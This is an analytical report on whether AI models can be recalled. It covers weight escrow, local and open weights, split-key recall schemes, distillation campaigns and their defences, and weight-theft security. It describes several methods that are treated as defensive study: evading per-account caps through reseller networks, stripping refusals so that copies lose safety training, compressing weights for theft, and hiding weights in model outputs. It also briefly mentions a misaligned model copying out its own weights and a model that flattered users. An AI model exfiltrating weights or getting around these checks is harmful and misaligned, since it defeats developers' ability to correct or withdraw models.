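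The escrow custodian's location also matters. A custodian in New York would have to obey a US order not to release the weights. One in Geneva might refuse, but the US government could stop the developer from sending the weights there, and another copy would give thieves another target. Escrow therefore protects a customer much better against the developer's bankruptcy than against intervention by the developer's government.

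**Licensed local weights** remove the need for a custodian because the customer already has a working copy, as with Mistral's on-premises models. Zach Meyers of the research centre CERRE told Raconteur that sovereignty was probably a major reason ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, bought a stake in Mistral. The drawback is the quality of the models. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen told journalists that Mistral had "fallen far behind" over the previous two years. In June the company was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion, which might help it catch up.

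A Polish customer that relies on Mistral's hosted service still depends on a foreign company, which the French government could in principle pressure. Poland therefore benefits mainly from having the weights, though it may also trust the French government more than the American one.

**Open-weight models** remove the original developer's power to cut off access and give countries a base for models in their own languages. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national projects that used Mistral's models wholly or partly, including Denmark's Danish Foundation Models, Bulgaria's BgGPT and Poland's PLLuM. ORF Middle East, part of an Indian think tank, judges that Chinese open-weight models are now good enough for most business work and cost far less than American closed ones.

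The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* argues that adopting Chinese models uncritically would replace one dependency with another. The new dependency would be different, because China cannot disable a copy already running in Warsaw, though it can stop its companies from publishing later models. CNAS wrote in October 2026 that draft export controls from Beijing might signal a retreat from open models. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen had warned in June that nobody should count on companies to keep publishing weights, and he wanted Europe to have several developers for that reason.

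**Training at home** would give a government the most control but is by far the hardest of the seven. On June 3, nine days before the suspension, the Commission proposed a package of laws and investment for semiconductors, cloud computing, AI and open-source software. One of the proposed laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act, aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission estimated the total investment at €422 billion over a decade but had not settled where the money would come from.

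The package would also restrict American suppliers less than its name suggests. Nolan reports that only about 10% of public cloud contracts would carry a strong sovereignty standard. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European suppliers, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under American pressure. Meyers thinks the same limits mean businesses need not fear it. The Act would directly affect only public buyers, and foreign companies could almost always sell to them if they showed that their services protected European interests.

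Electron Libre's *Fable 5*, a French commentary, argues that Europe has plenty of strategies and speeches but lacks technological results. A published target is weak evidence that a model will be built, especially without confirmed funding, and a campaign speech is even weaker evidence. Better evidence would be chips that a European laboratory has received, electricity it has secured, or a large public contract for a model it has trained.

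Local control depends on access to advanced chips, whose export the United States restricts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It exempts chips for companies with American headquarters, if they meet reporting requirements. An American company can therefore equip a data centre in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian company can, which favours local servers under American control over domestic training.

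Countries on good terms with Washington may get better treatment. The same month, the United States agreed to allow exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars to Qatar, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Lawfare notes that the administration signalled support in May 2025 for training frontier models in the Gulf states. A model trained there would belong to its local developer, and the United States could not switch it off, though it could still refuse to sell the chips needed to train the next one.

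### One country's safeguard is another's weakness

The case for local control and the case for recall are both sound, but they conflict. A developer that finds a dangerous fault needs to be able to correct every copy quickly, but a country that relies on the model for its hospitals and power grid needs to know that nobody abroad can take it away during a trade dispute. The same mechanism allows both the correction and the withdrawal, and the country can't tell in advance how the people who control it will use it.

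The French council adds that large technology companies have exaggerated AI's dangers to justify keeping the best models for themselves. That suspicion may be fair for some of their arguments, but developers still need to be able to recall models. An OpenAI update that made its model flatter people harmed ordinary users, and the company had reason to correct it whether or not AI could cause a catastrophe.

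Recalling models from foreign customers can also weaken a developer's power to do so again. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might give the United States more leverage in the short term but encourage allies to reduce their dependence later. Suppose a recall could at first stop 90% of a model's harmful use, but only 60% after foreign customers moved to copies the developer couldn't reach. If that use would otherwise cause 10 units of harm a month for five months, the later recall would prevent 30 units of harm instead of 45.

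A faulty model could still be withdrawn under local control. The EU has its own power to request a recall, and a European developer would find that request harder to ignore than a foreign one would. But the power to withdraw a model would be divided among the governments that held copies. If ten countries each held a copy and each had an independent 80% chance of acting on a warning within a week, eight copies would be corrected on average, but the chance of all ten acting would be only 11%. Eight out of ten would be a good result for a defect like flattery, but if the model could help someone build a biological weapon, the two remaining copies could be enough to cause a disaster.

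### Sharing control of the switch

A developer and a foreign government could agree in advance on the grounds for a recall. They might allow one for a serious safety fault, a theft of the weights or a severe jailbreak, but not for tariffs, sanctions or a dispute over prices. This would exclude the clearest abuses, but it would not have settled the argument in June over how serious the jailbreak was. The two sides would also need a common way to measure severity, such as the scale that Anthropic has begun drafting with other companies, and somebody to apply it.

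They could also divide the decision among the developer, the host government and an independent body. Engineers can split a decryption key into three parts, one for each holder, so that any two parts are enough to run the model. Any two holders could then stop it by refusing to renew their parts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each holder would support a justified recall 80% of the time and an unjustified one 10% of the time, and that they decide independently.

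| Who has to agree to a recall | Justified recall goes ahead | Unjustified recall goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One holder, acting alone | 80% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 99.2% | 27.1% |
| Any two of three | 89.6% | 2.8% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of the three holders works better in both respects than relying on a single holder. Requiring all three would give the host government a veto, and about half of justified recalls would fail.

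These figures depend on the holders deciding independently, which they may not do. An American developer has to follow a US government order whatever it thinks of the evidence. If the independent body were also in the United States and had to obey such orders, the US government would control two parts of the key and could stop the model by itself. The body would need to be based somewhere that neither government controls, with staff who could judge technical evidence quickly.

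The holders would also need similar information. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, a US executive order of June 2 asks developers to show their strongest models to the American government before any other trusted partner. The French council gives this period of early access as 30 days. Foreign officials who first saw a model at its public release would have trouble judging an urgent American warning about it. It would help to sell AI systems together with the means for buyers to evaluate them, as IFP suggests.

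A committee may also take days to do what Anthropic did in under five hours. Letting the developer stop a model on its own for 72 hours could solve this. After that, the host government and the independent body could jointly restart the local copy. Under such a rule, a European copy of Fable 5 could have resumed on June 15 if both had found the evidence weak. The US government would have to accept this rule in advance, since it could otherwise refuse to let the weights leave the country, but it has not offered to do so.

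A simpler precaution, which a government can take without anyone's permission, is to use a hosted frontier model for most work and keep a weaker open-weight model tested and ready for hospitals and other essential services. *Beyond the Binary* favours tiered release of open weights, which could help keep such models available while developers hold back the most dangerous ones. The government would have to pay for spare computing capacity and accept worse results during a shutdown. But the developer could withdraw a faulty model without interrupting a hospital's work, and the hospital would have less reason to demand a copy that nobody can recall.

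## Experiments and incident reports on copying a model through its outputs

A company that cannot obtain a model's weights can still collect the model's answers and train its own model on them. This technique is called distillation, and developers also use it legitimately. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. An outsider who distils a model ends up with weights that the original developer can't switch off. The evidence on how well this works comes from small controlled experiments and from developers' reports of much larger campaigns against them.

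### How a student learns from a teacher

Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the "teacher" and the model that learns from them the "student". The student is usually a fairly capable model already. The distiller chooses prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as a few thousand programming problems. It sends them to the teacher, saves the answers and often throws out the bad ones. Then it adjusts the student's weights so that the student is more likely to produce the teacher's answers.

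At each point in an answer, a model has a probability for every possible next token. Suppose a teacher is completing the sentence "The clause is" and gives "void" 60%, "invalid" 30% and "binding" 10%. A distiller who can see these figures can train the student to match them. If P is the teacher's probability for a token and Q is the student's, training reduces this quantity, the loss:

Loss from full probabilities = −Σ P(token) × log Q(token)

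The sum covers every token in the dictionary at every position in the answer, and it is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A distiller who sees only text knows which token the teacher picked and nothing about the others, so the loss has one term for each position:

Loss from text alone = −Σ log Q(chosen token)

If the teacher wrote "void" and the student had given that word a probability of 20%, the loss at that position is 1.61, using natural logarithms. Raising the probability to 50% reduces the loss to 0.69. The student doesn't learn from this answer that "invalid" would also have been reasonable. But if the distiller asks the same question many times, "invalid" will appear in roughly 30% of the answers. The distiller can therefore estimate the teacher's probabilities from text alone, so hiding them means that copying takes more queries but doesn't prevent it.

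Most customers only want a model's text, and since 2024 developers have had a security reason to withhold the token scores behind it. That year, Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 in requests, as described in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. A model's final layer turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every token. The list is much shorter than the set of tokens, which leaves a mathematical pattern in the scores, and anyone who collects enough scores can use the pattern to reconstruct the layer. The researchers also found the length of the list inside GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering that model's final layer would cost under $2,000.

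OpenAI and Google changed their services in response to the 2024 attack. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that many providers have since restricted access to probabilities. The 2024 attack obtained actual weights, but only those of the final layer, and nobody can run a model from that layer alone. Distillation produces a model that behaves similarly to the original, at least on the kinds of question the distiller asked, but has none of the original weights.

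### How much ability gets across

*DeepSeek-R1*, a paper published by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, provides a good measurement of how well a model can be copied through its outputs. DeepSeek trained smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model. On a hard American mathematics exam, the best of these models from the Qwen family solved 72.6% of the problems, compared with R1's 79.8%. The same starting model solved only 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error, without R1's answers. However, DeepSeek owned R1 and could use its full written reasoning, which hosted services now tend to hide.

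Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested what happens when a provider hides a model's working. He collected a Qwen model's answers to 10,000 prompts (3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 general instructions) and used them to train a smaller Qwen model. When trained on complete answers, the smaller model solved 67.8% of a set of competition mathematics problems. When trained on only the final results, it solved 31.4%. Its programming score did not fall, because a finished program, unlike a final numerical answer, contains much of the reasoning needed to produce it.

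The student was already capable before the experiment, and training on answers without reasoning probably taught it to skip steps it could have worked out itself. This may explain some of the damage in mathematics. The programming result matters more for recall, because the Fable 5 hacking abilities that worried the US government consist largely of reading and writing code. Hiding a model's reasoning may protect those abilities less well than it protects mathematical ability.

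Distillation can have different results with larger student models and harder skills. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a February 2026 essay, calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged". A laboratory with no training method for some skill can gain a lot quickly from a stronger model's answers. But researchers have seen answers from a particular teacher model make a student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict.

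A copied model may not inherit the original's safety training, because the distiller chooses which outputs to train on. A student trained on refusals would presumably learn to refuse, but a distiller who wants an obedient model can leave them out. Distillation also can't copy a safety classifier, because the classifier runs alongside the model. DeepSeek seems to have chosen outputs that teach a different kind of caution. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude to write censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to steer away from those subjects.

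Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to a student model. It also says that in Anthropic's own research, distilled models could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects. This is plausible, since better general reasoning helps with almost any task. But Anthropic gives no scores for the finding, and Jiang's experiment measured mathematics, programming and conversation, not refusals or dangerous abilities. The claim that abilities transfer is therefore much better supported than any estimate of how much caution the student loses.

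### The campaigns that developers report

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the companies went through resellers who ran large networks of accounts. They mostly wanted Claude's ability to program, use tools and carry out long tasks. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the three companies "with high confidence", using network addresses, account details and, in some cases, evidence from other companies that had seen the same behaviour.

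Its September report accused seven developers and gave much larger figures.

| Developer | Published | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not stated | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February | Not stated | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February | Not stated | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | September | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | September | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
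| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | September | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |

The other two were MiniMax, which Anthropic says set up a reseller through a shell company, and SenseTime, which bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

These counts overstate the number of training examples. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers to those customers, so part of the traffic was customer service. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Others used Claude to grade answers or write practice problems, which helps train a student model but doesn't give it answers to imitate.

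OpenAI had made a similar complaint 11 days before Anthropic's first report. In a memo to a House committee, it said DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories and had found new ways to disguise its collection, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Just Security reported that the same month, Google's threat researchers documented attempts to extract Gemini's abilities. In testimony to Congress in April, Mahmood named xAI as another accuser.

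NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026) names six companies and calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. It also says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5.

### How far to believe the accusers

The accusers all compete with the companies they accuse, and distillation gives them a flattering explanation for why cheap Chinese models perform well. Anthropic also supports restrictions on chip exports to China, and it argued in its February report that people who don't know about distillation wrongly take Chinese progress as a sign that those restrictions have failed.

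This is a reason to be more careful with their conclusions than with their counts. A host can see who sends it requests and how many, but it usually can't see what a rival does with the answers. Anthropic had more evidence in some cases. It says SenseTime's staff used Claude to write their distillation software and to start and monitor training runs, and it compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with MiniMax's published product plans. The evidence that large-scale collection took place is therefore strong, but the evidence on how much it improved any particular model is much weaker.

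The government's advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August, so the original R1 cannot have learned from it. DeepSeek may have used it for later versions. The advisory's claim about Fable 5 is also uncertain, because Anthropic's report of the same month describes the campaigns it detected as aimed at its Opus models.

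Interconnects doubted that distillation was crucial to the skills of the leading Chinese models. It judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a "negligible" effect on the company's next model, while the volume collected by Moonshot and MiniMax could help meaningfully. A stronger reason for doubt is that the best models now depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its own successes and failures. Another model's answers can't replace those attempts, so the student's developer still needs a lot of its own computing power. But the essay came out before the September figures, in which DeepSeek made 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days, about 80 times as many as in the campaign Interconnects had assessed.

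The accused have given only partial answers. DeepSeek acknowledged in a 2025 paper in *Nature* that web pages used to train the base model for R1 included text written by OpenAI's models, but denied adding such text intentionally. That does not address the campaigns of 2026. After the agencies published their advisory, China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). The threat is not evidence for or against the accusations.

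Lichtenberg (2026) linked Anthropic's complaint to an old dispute over how to tell fraud from normal industry practice. American academics and small developers have trained on the outputs of hosted models for years, even though the terms of service forbid using them to train competing models. Interconnects says that nobody has taken action against them. Using stolen payment cards and false identities is clearly fraud, but training on outputs is common.

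### The price of 16 million answers

Suppose each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report produced an answer of 1,000 tokens, and the distiller paid $15 for every million tokens:

16,000,000 × 1,000 = 16 billion tokens

16,000 million tokens × $15 per million = $240,000

A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so this would be a tiny fraction of the price. But 1,000 tokens per exchange is probably too low, because the companies mainly wanted examples of programming and long tasks. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000, which at $15 per million tokens comes to between $2.4 million and $6 million. The price at list rates may be lower, because some of those tokens would be input, such as files and earlier messages, which providers usually charge less for.

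The buyers may have paid less than list rates. The agencies say that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams, and Anthropic says resellers used stolen cards and login keys. But the estimate also leaves out failed experiments, the work of writing prompts and the computing power needed to train the student.

With the same assumptions, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cost about $2.3 million at 1,000 tokens each and between $23 million and $57 million at Interconnects' lengths. A developer that raises prices or blocks cheap subscriptions could make a company reconsider a campaign that large, but a cost of $240,000 would hardly deter a large firm.

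Training on 16 billion tokens of Claude's answers does not give a company everything Anthropic produced with its much larger budget. The company still needs a strong starting model, which it can build itself or get by downloading someone else's weights.

### What the defences achieve

Hosts can limit how much each account uses. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or over 800 per account. A cap of 100 exchanges per account per day would have reduced that to about 350,000. But Anthropic found a reseller running more than 20,000 accounts at once, enough for 2 million exchanges a day under the same cap. Legitimate programmers who use Claude heavily would also reach the limit by mid-morning. Checking identities makes new accounts harder to create, and so makes the cap harder to evade.

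To detect distillation, developers look for patterns across accounts, since a single request to analyse some data seems ordinary. Anthropic uses classifiers to find repetitive requests aimed at one skill, shares information with other companies and tries to trace groups of accounts to one organisation. It caught MiniMax's campaign in progress. Martindale points out that conversation records that distillers buy from other services are harder to deal with, because the people who held those conversations may have been ordinary users.

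Claude and several OpenAI models now show a summary of their reasoning instead of the original. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests the company's latest methods have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower" than before.

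This is a large reduction, but it includes only the campaigns Anthropic notices, and it measures how much data they collected rather than how capable the resulting student models are. A 90% cut to a campaign the size of Alibaba's would leave about 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as the three companies in the February report made combined. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 million, which is 150 times the number of prompts in Jiang's experiment. If Jiang's results apply to larger models, the missing reasoning would make those answers less useful for teaching mathematics, but perhaps no less useful for teaching programming.

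The agencies also recommend altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. Jiang tested several ways of doing this. Rewording the answers did not consistently harm the student, and the heaviest rewording came with a slightly higher mathematics score, 69.4%. Replacing 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones lowered the student's conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10 but left its mathematics and programming largely intact. Of the nine defences he tried, including limits on answer length, only removing the reasoning had a substantial effect, and only on mathematics.

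His distiller was as naive as possible, asking each question once and using every answer. A better-prepared distiller should do at least as well, so his negative results are convincing for this pair of models. But both models came from the Qwen family, and a defence might work better when the student is less like its teacher.

Libon and colleagues examined a subtler method, which nudges the teacher towards words that are likely to spoil a student's training. In the original test, students lost about 40% of their accuracy on school mathematics problems when the teacher lost 20%. That already seems a large loss for honest customers. The researchers then let the attacker process the answers in simple ways on its own computers, and the student's accuracy rose significantly. They warn that a defence tested only against a weak attacker can give companies and regulators false confidence. They also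 report that leaked source code from Claude Code showed Anthropic's service adding made-up tool descriptions to some sessions, so providers do use altered material in practice.

Wrong answers sent to an innocent customer could do serious harm. A hospital whose software sends thousands of similar queries might look like a distiller, and it would have no way of knowing that the answers were deliberately wrong.

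A watermark does less damage. It leaves a statistical pattern in the teacher's text that investigators can look for later. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) notes that a watermark can help prove copying but does not prevent it, and that most kinds still change the teacher's choice of words somewhat. Such proof could help enforce the FRONTIER Act's proposed rule on models distilled from a suspended model, at least against American developers.

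Anthropic's secret limits on Fable 5 were also aimed at competitors. In launch documents quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic and treated them as separate from its visible safeguards against distillation. The limits stayed secret for only a day, which is too short to show whether hidden limits slow competitors down.

The company has had more success with strictly controlling who can use a model. By September it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which only approved customers could use, but restricting access this way gives up most of the market. Interconnects predicts that no leading laboratory will soon stop selling API access to its best models, and Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can stop distillation altogether.

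Strong safeguards on one model can also lead distillers to target another. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up when the safeguards spoiled its results, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival American model because it thought their protections were weaker.

### A recall stops the lessons and leaves the student

When a developer withdraws a model, distillers can no longer collect its answers to train a student model. They keep the answers they already have, and any student they have trained still works. If they publish the student's weights, even they can't recall it.

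Rivals can collect a model's outputs very quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Fable 5 was public for three days before the June suspension. At the highest rate Anthropic recorded for Alibaba, a distiller could collect almost 9 million exchanges in three days. Anthropic had strengthened its detection for Fable 5's launch, so a distiller might have managed far fewer. Still, if a developer takes a month to notice a dangerous ability, a determined rival has probably had time to collect what it wants.

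An intruder who steals a model's weights gets an equal copy at once, whereas a student takes time to train and release and may be only a partial imitation. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said in an April 2026 White House memo described by ASIS International that distilled products could appear comparable "on select benchmarks". A student that matches its teacher on a few tests may still be worse at other tasks.

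The difference greatly affects how much harm a recall prevents. In the earlier example, a developer controls 90% of the harmful use, the model causes 10 units of harm a month, and someone notices the problem after one month. The figures below add a student model that arrives after three months. The partial copy allows 40% of the harm that the original would.

| What others can use instead | Harm avoided by the recall |
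|---|---|
| Nothing until an equal model appears after six months | 45 |
| A partial copy after three months, then an equal model after six | 34.2 |
| An equal copy after three months | 18 |

With the partial copy, the recall is fully effective for two months and 60% effective for the next three, which gives 0.9 × 10 × (2 + 1.8) = 34.2. So distillation can reduce a recall's value without eliminating it.

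The 40% figure is invented, and for some dangers a percentage is misleading. If an attack takes ten steps and the student model can't do one of them, an amateur may fail, while an expert who can do that step unaided may need no other help. It is hard to tell from benchmark averages which case applies.

Withdrawing a teacher model slows a distiller that still needs it. A company that uses a Claude model to grade its student model's work, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did, loses both the grading and the answers when that Claude model is withdrawn. It may then turn to an older Claude model or another developer's model, so the delay depends on how much better the withdrawn teacher was than its replacement.

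A student model may also pick up its teacher's defects. If a company had trained a model on answers from the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI's rollback would not have changed that model. If OpenAI knew about the copying, it could have warned the company, but only the company could have retrained the model.

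## Security assessments and known leaks of model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself, whereas distillation gives a rival only an imitation. The developer can still switch off its own copies but cannot reach the stolen one, so whoever holds it can keep using it after a recall.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, lists only two things a thief still needs after stealing a model's weights. One is computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The other is the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together, which a thief might work out from the weights. The thief also needs software to serve the model, but could adapt the free programs used for open-weight models.

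Hardware is a bigger obstacle for an individual. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up about a terabyte, far more than a laptop's memory can hold. But the on-premises version of Gemini runs on a single machine with eight Nvidia chips. A company or an intelligence agency could easily afford one. A lone hacker would probably have to rent it, and a cloud company that learned what the hacker was running could cut off the service.

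A thief doesn't receive the developer's later versions either, so a stolen model keeps its faults and gradually falls behind.

How much a theft weakens a recall depends on what the thief does with the copy. In the earlier example, the developer controls 90% of the harmful use, notices a fault after one month and has a six-month lead, so a recall avoids 45 units of harm. If a thief keeps the copy private and accounts for another 10% of the harmful use, the recall avoids 40 units. If the thief posts the copy online two months after release, anyone can switch to it, so the recall avoids only 9.

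### RAND's five levels

Companies and outside assessors now mostly use a scale that RAND devised to describe the security of model weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff from leading AI companies and six government security specialists, and studied published cases. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and listed 38 methods of attack in nine groups. The methods include exploiting software flaws, using stolen passwords, bribing staff, tampering with suppliers' equipment and breaking in with weapons. Experts then rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for each class.

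Each of the resulting security levels has a class of attackers that it should stop, and includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Logins that need more than a password; standard commercial security tools |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; security reviews by outsiders |
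| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them difficult |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when serving users |

A developer with excellent software security can still lose its weights through a bribed employee or a second copy guarded less carefully. Every cloud partner's copy therefore adds risk, as do the old weights Anthropic has promised to keep.

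The experts largely agreed about Levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about higher levels. Some thought the Level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The feasibility ratings also only roughly summarize opinion, because nobody can run a controlled trial of a state trying to steal model weights. A developer that meets the Level 3 list has taken sensible precautions but can't be sure which attackers they would stop.

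RAND judged in 2024 that Level 5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

### What the developers say they have reached

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4, under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard. It described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. One requires two people to authorise access to the weights. The company also had "preliminary" limits on outgoing data, and said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

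This is close to RAND's Level 3, but the two scales don't match at higher levels. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an outside assessment from August 2025, treats Anthropic's ASL-4 as similar to RAND's Level 5. The assessment found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights from states, and doubted that the company would manage this before AI greatly accelerated AI research. Google DeepMind planned to go no higher than Level 4, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost.

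Anthropic weakened its commitment in February 2026. Its earlier policy had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time. GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, reports that the company now argues some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since it might otherwise fall behind. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the change, notes that the ASL-3 protections remain and must now cover insiders. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry include RAND's Level 4. The commentary objects that if those recommendations describe what safety requires, a company that does less falls short of its own standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in effect from July, still keeps the industry recommendations in a separate section.

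*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside analysis from 2026, puts the leading companies at roughly Level 3. This matches what Anthropic says about itself, but the match only modestly supports the estimate because outsiders have to rely heavily on what companies publish. If the estimate is right, the developers can probably keep their weights from criminals but can't count on keeping them from a determined state.

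*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements for a stronger level of security, Level 5, with contributions from senior security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI. The goal is for developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

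Their design puts the weights on an air-gapped network and is meant mainly for models that a company uses to automate its own research. A developer that followed it would have to choose between selling a model online and giving it the strongest protection. RAND hoped that specialised hardware might eventually allow both, but the hardware had yet to be developed.

Thiergart and colleagues also found gaps in current chips. The memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the computer's main processor, and chip makers' security guarantees exclude physical attacks. This is a particular weakness for on-premises models. The draft also covers the possibility that a misaligned model copies its own weights out.

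### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Weights are much bigger than a password file or a customer list, and a developer can use this against a thief by limiting how fast data may leave the machines that hold them:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1 terabyte

1 terabyte ÷ 1 gigabyte per second = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes

1 terabyte ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days

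Nobody could investigate an alarm and stop the first transfer without automatic blocking. The second leaves time for people to notice and respond.

A thief can steal model weights faster by compressing them first. Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but a thief can compress them further because the stolen file doesn't have to work until someone rebuilds it. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) reduced a small Qwen model from 16 bits per parameter to a little over one. They then rebuilt the model and repaired it with extra training, using about 0.01% as much data as its original training. It scored 54.9% on a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 56.5% before compression. They estimate that compression could cut the time for a theft from months to days.

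One byte is eight bits, so compressing the trillion-parameter model to one bit per parameter would shrink it to 125 gigabytes.

| Limit on outgoing data | One byte per parameter | One bit per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte per second | 17 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 1.4 days |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days | 14 days |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years | 145 days |

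The right-hand column may be too pessimistic. A larger, 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 70.5% to 48.5% on the same test when compressed to about 1.5 bits per parameter, although the researchers gave it only a twentieth as much repair training. They suspect that bigger models are easier to compress, but their evidence is mainly how closely the rebuilt weights matched the originals, and they did not run full tests on their largest models. Developers setting a limit should still allow for heavy compression, since too generous a limit could let the weights leak.

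RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to accommodate, while others thought they would fail and disrupt legitimate work. Both sides have a point, because the right limit depends on how much data the machines need to send. A store of old weights needs to send almost nothing, while a popular chatbot might send 1,000 gigabytes of answers a day, an average of 11.6 megabytes per second. A thief who could use all of that capacity could copy a one-terabyte model in a day.

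Thiergart and colleagues therefore suggest processing the model's answers before they leave the protected area, for example by removing its written reasoning. They want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if an intruder takes over the software. But under their draft, the limit would also force the developer to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted physical media, which might make it impractical to train one model across several data centres.

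### Checking that answers are only answers

An intruder who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, tested a way to detect this. A model picks its tokens at random, but a starting number called a seed determines the random choices, so a separate, trusted machine with the same model and seed should make almost the same ones. If the server's answer contains tokens that the model was very unlikely to pick with that seed, the trusted machine flags it.

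The match isn't perfect, because tiny differences in how chips do arithmetic occasionally change a token. A thief could hide data among these harmless mismatches. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic. For a one-terabyte model and 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, that limit raises the minimum time for an undetected theft from about one day to more than 200, by which time the stolen model might have lost much of its value.

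Compression would undo part of this gain, because a 125-gigabyte copy would take only 25 days at 5 gigabytes a day. That is still much longer than a few hours, but the researchers tested only models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. The paper also gives the false-alarm rate as under 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. Staff could have up to 100 times as many false alarms to investigate at the higher rate.

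These checks monitor the network, so they would not catch an employee who carried the weights out on a portable drive. They also would not protect a copy at a partner's site unless the partner used them too.

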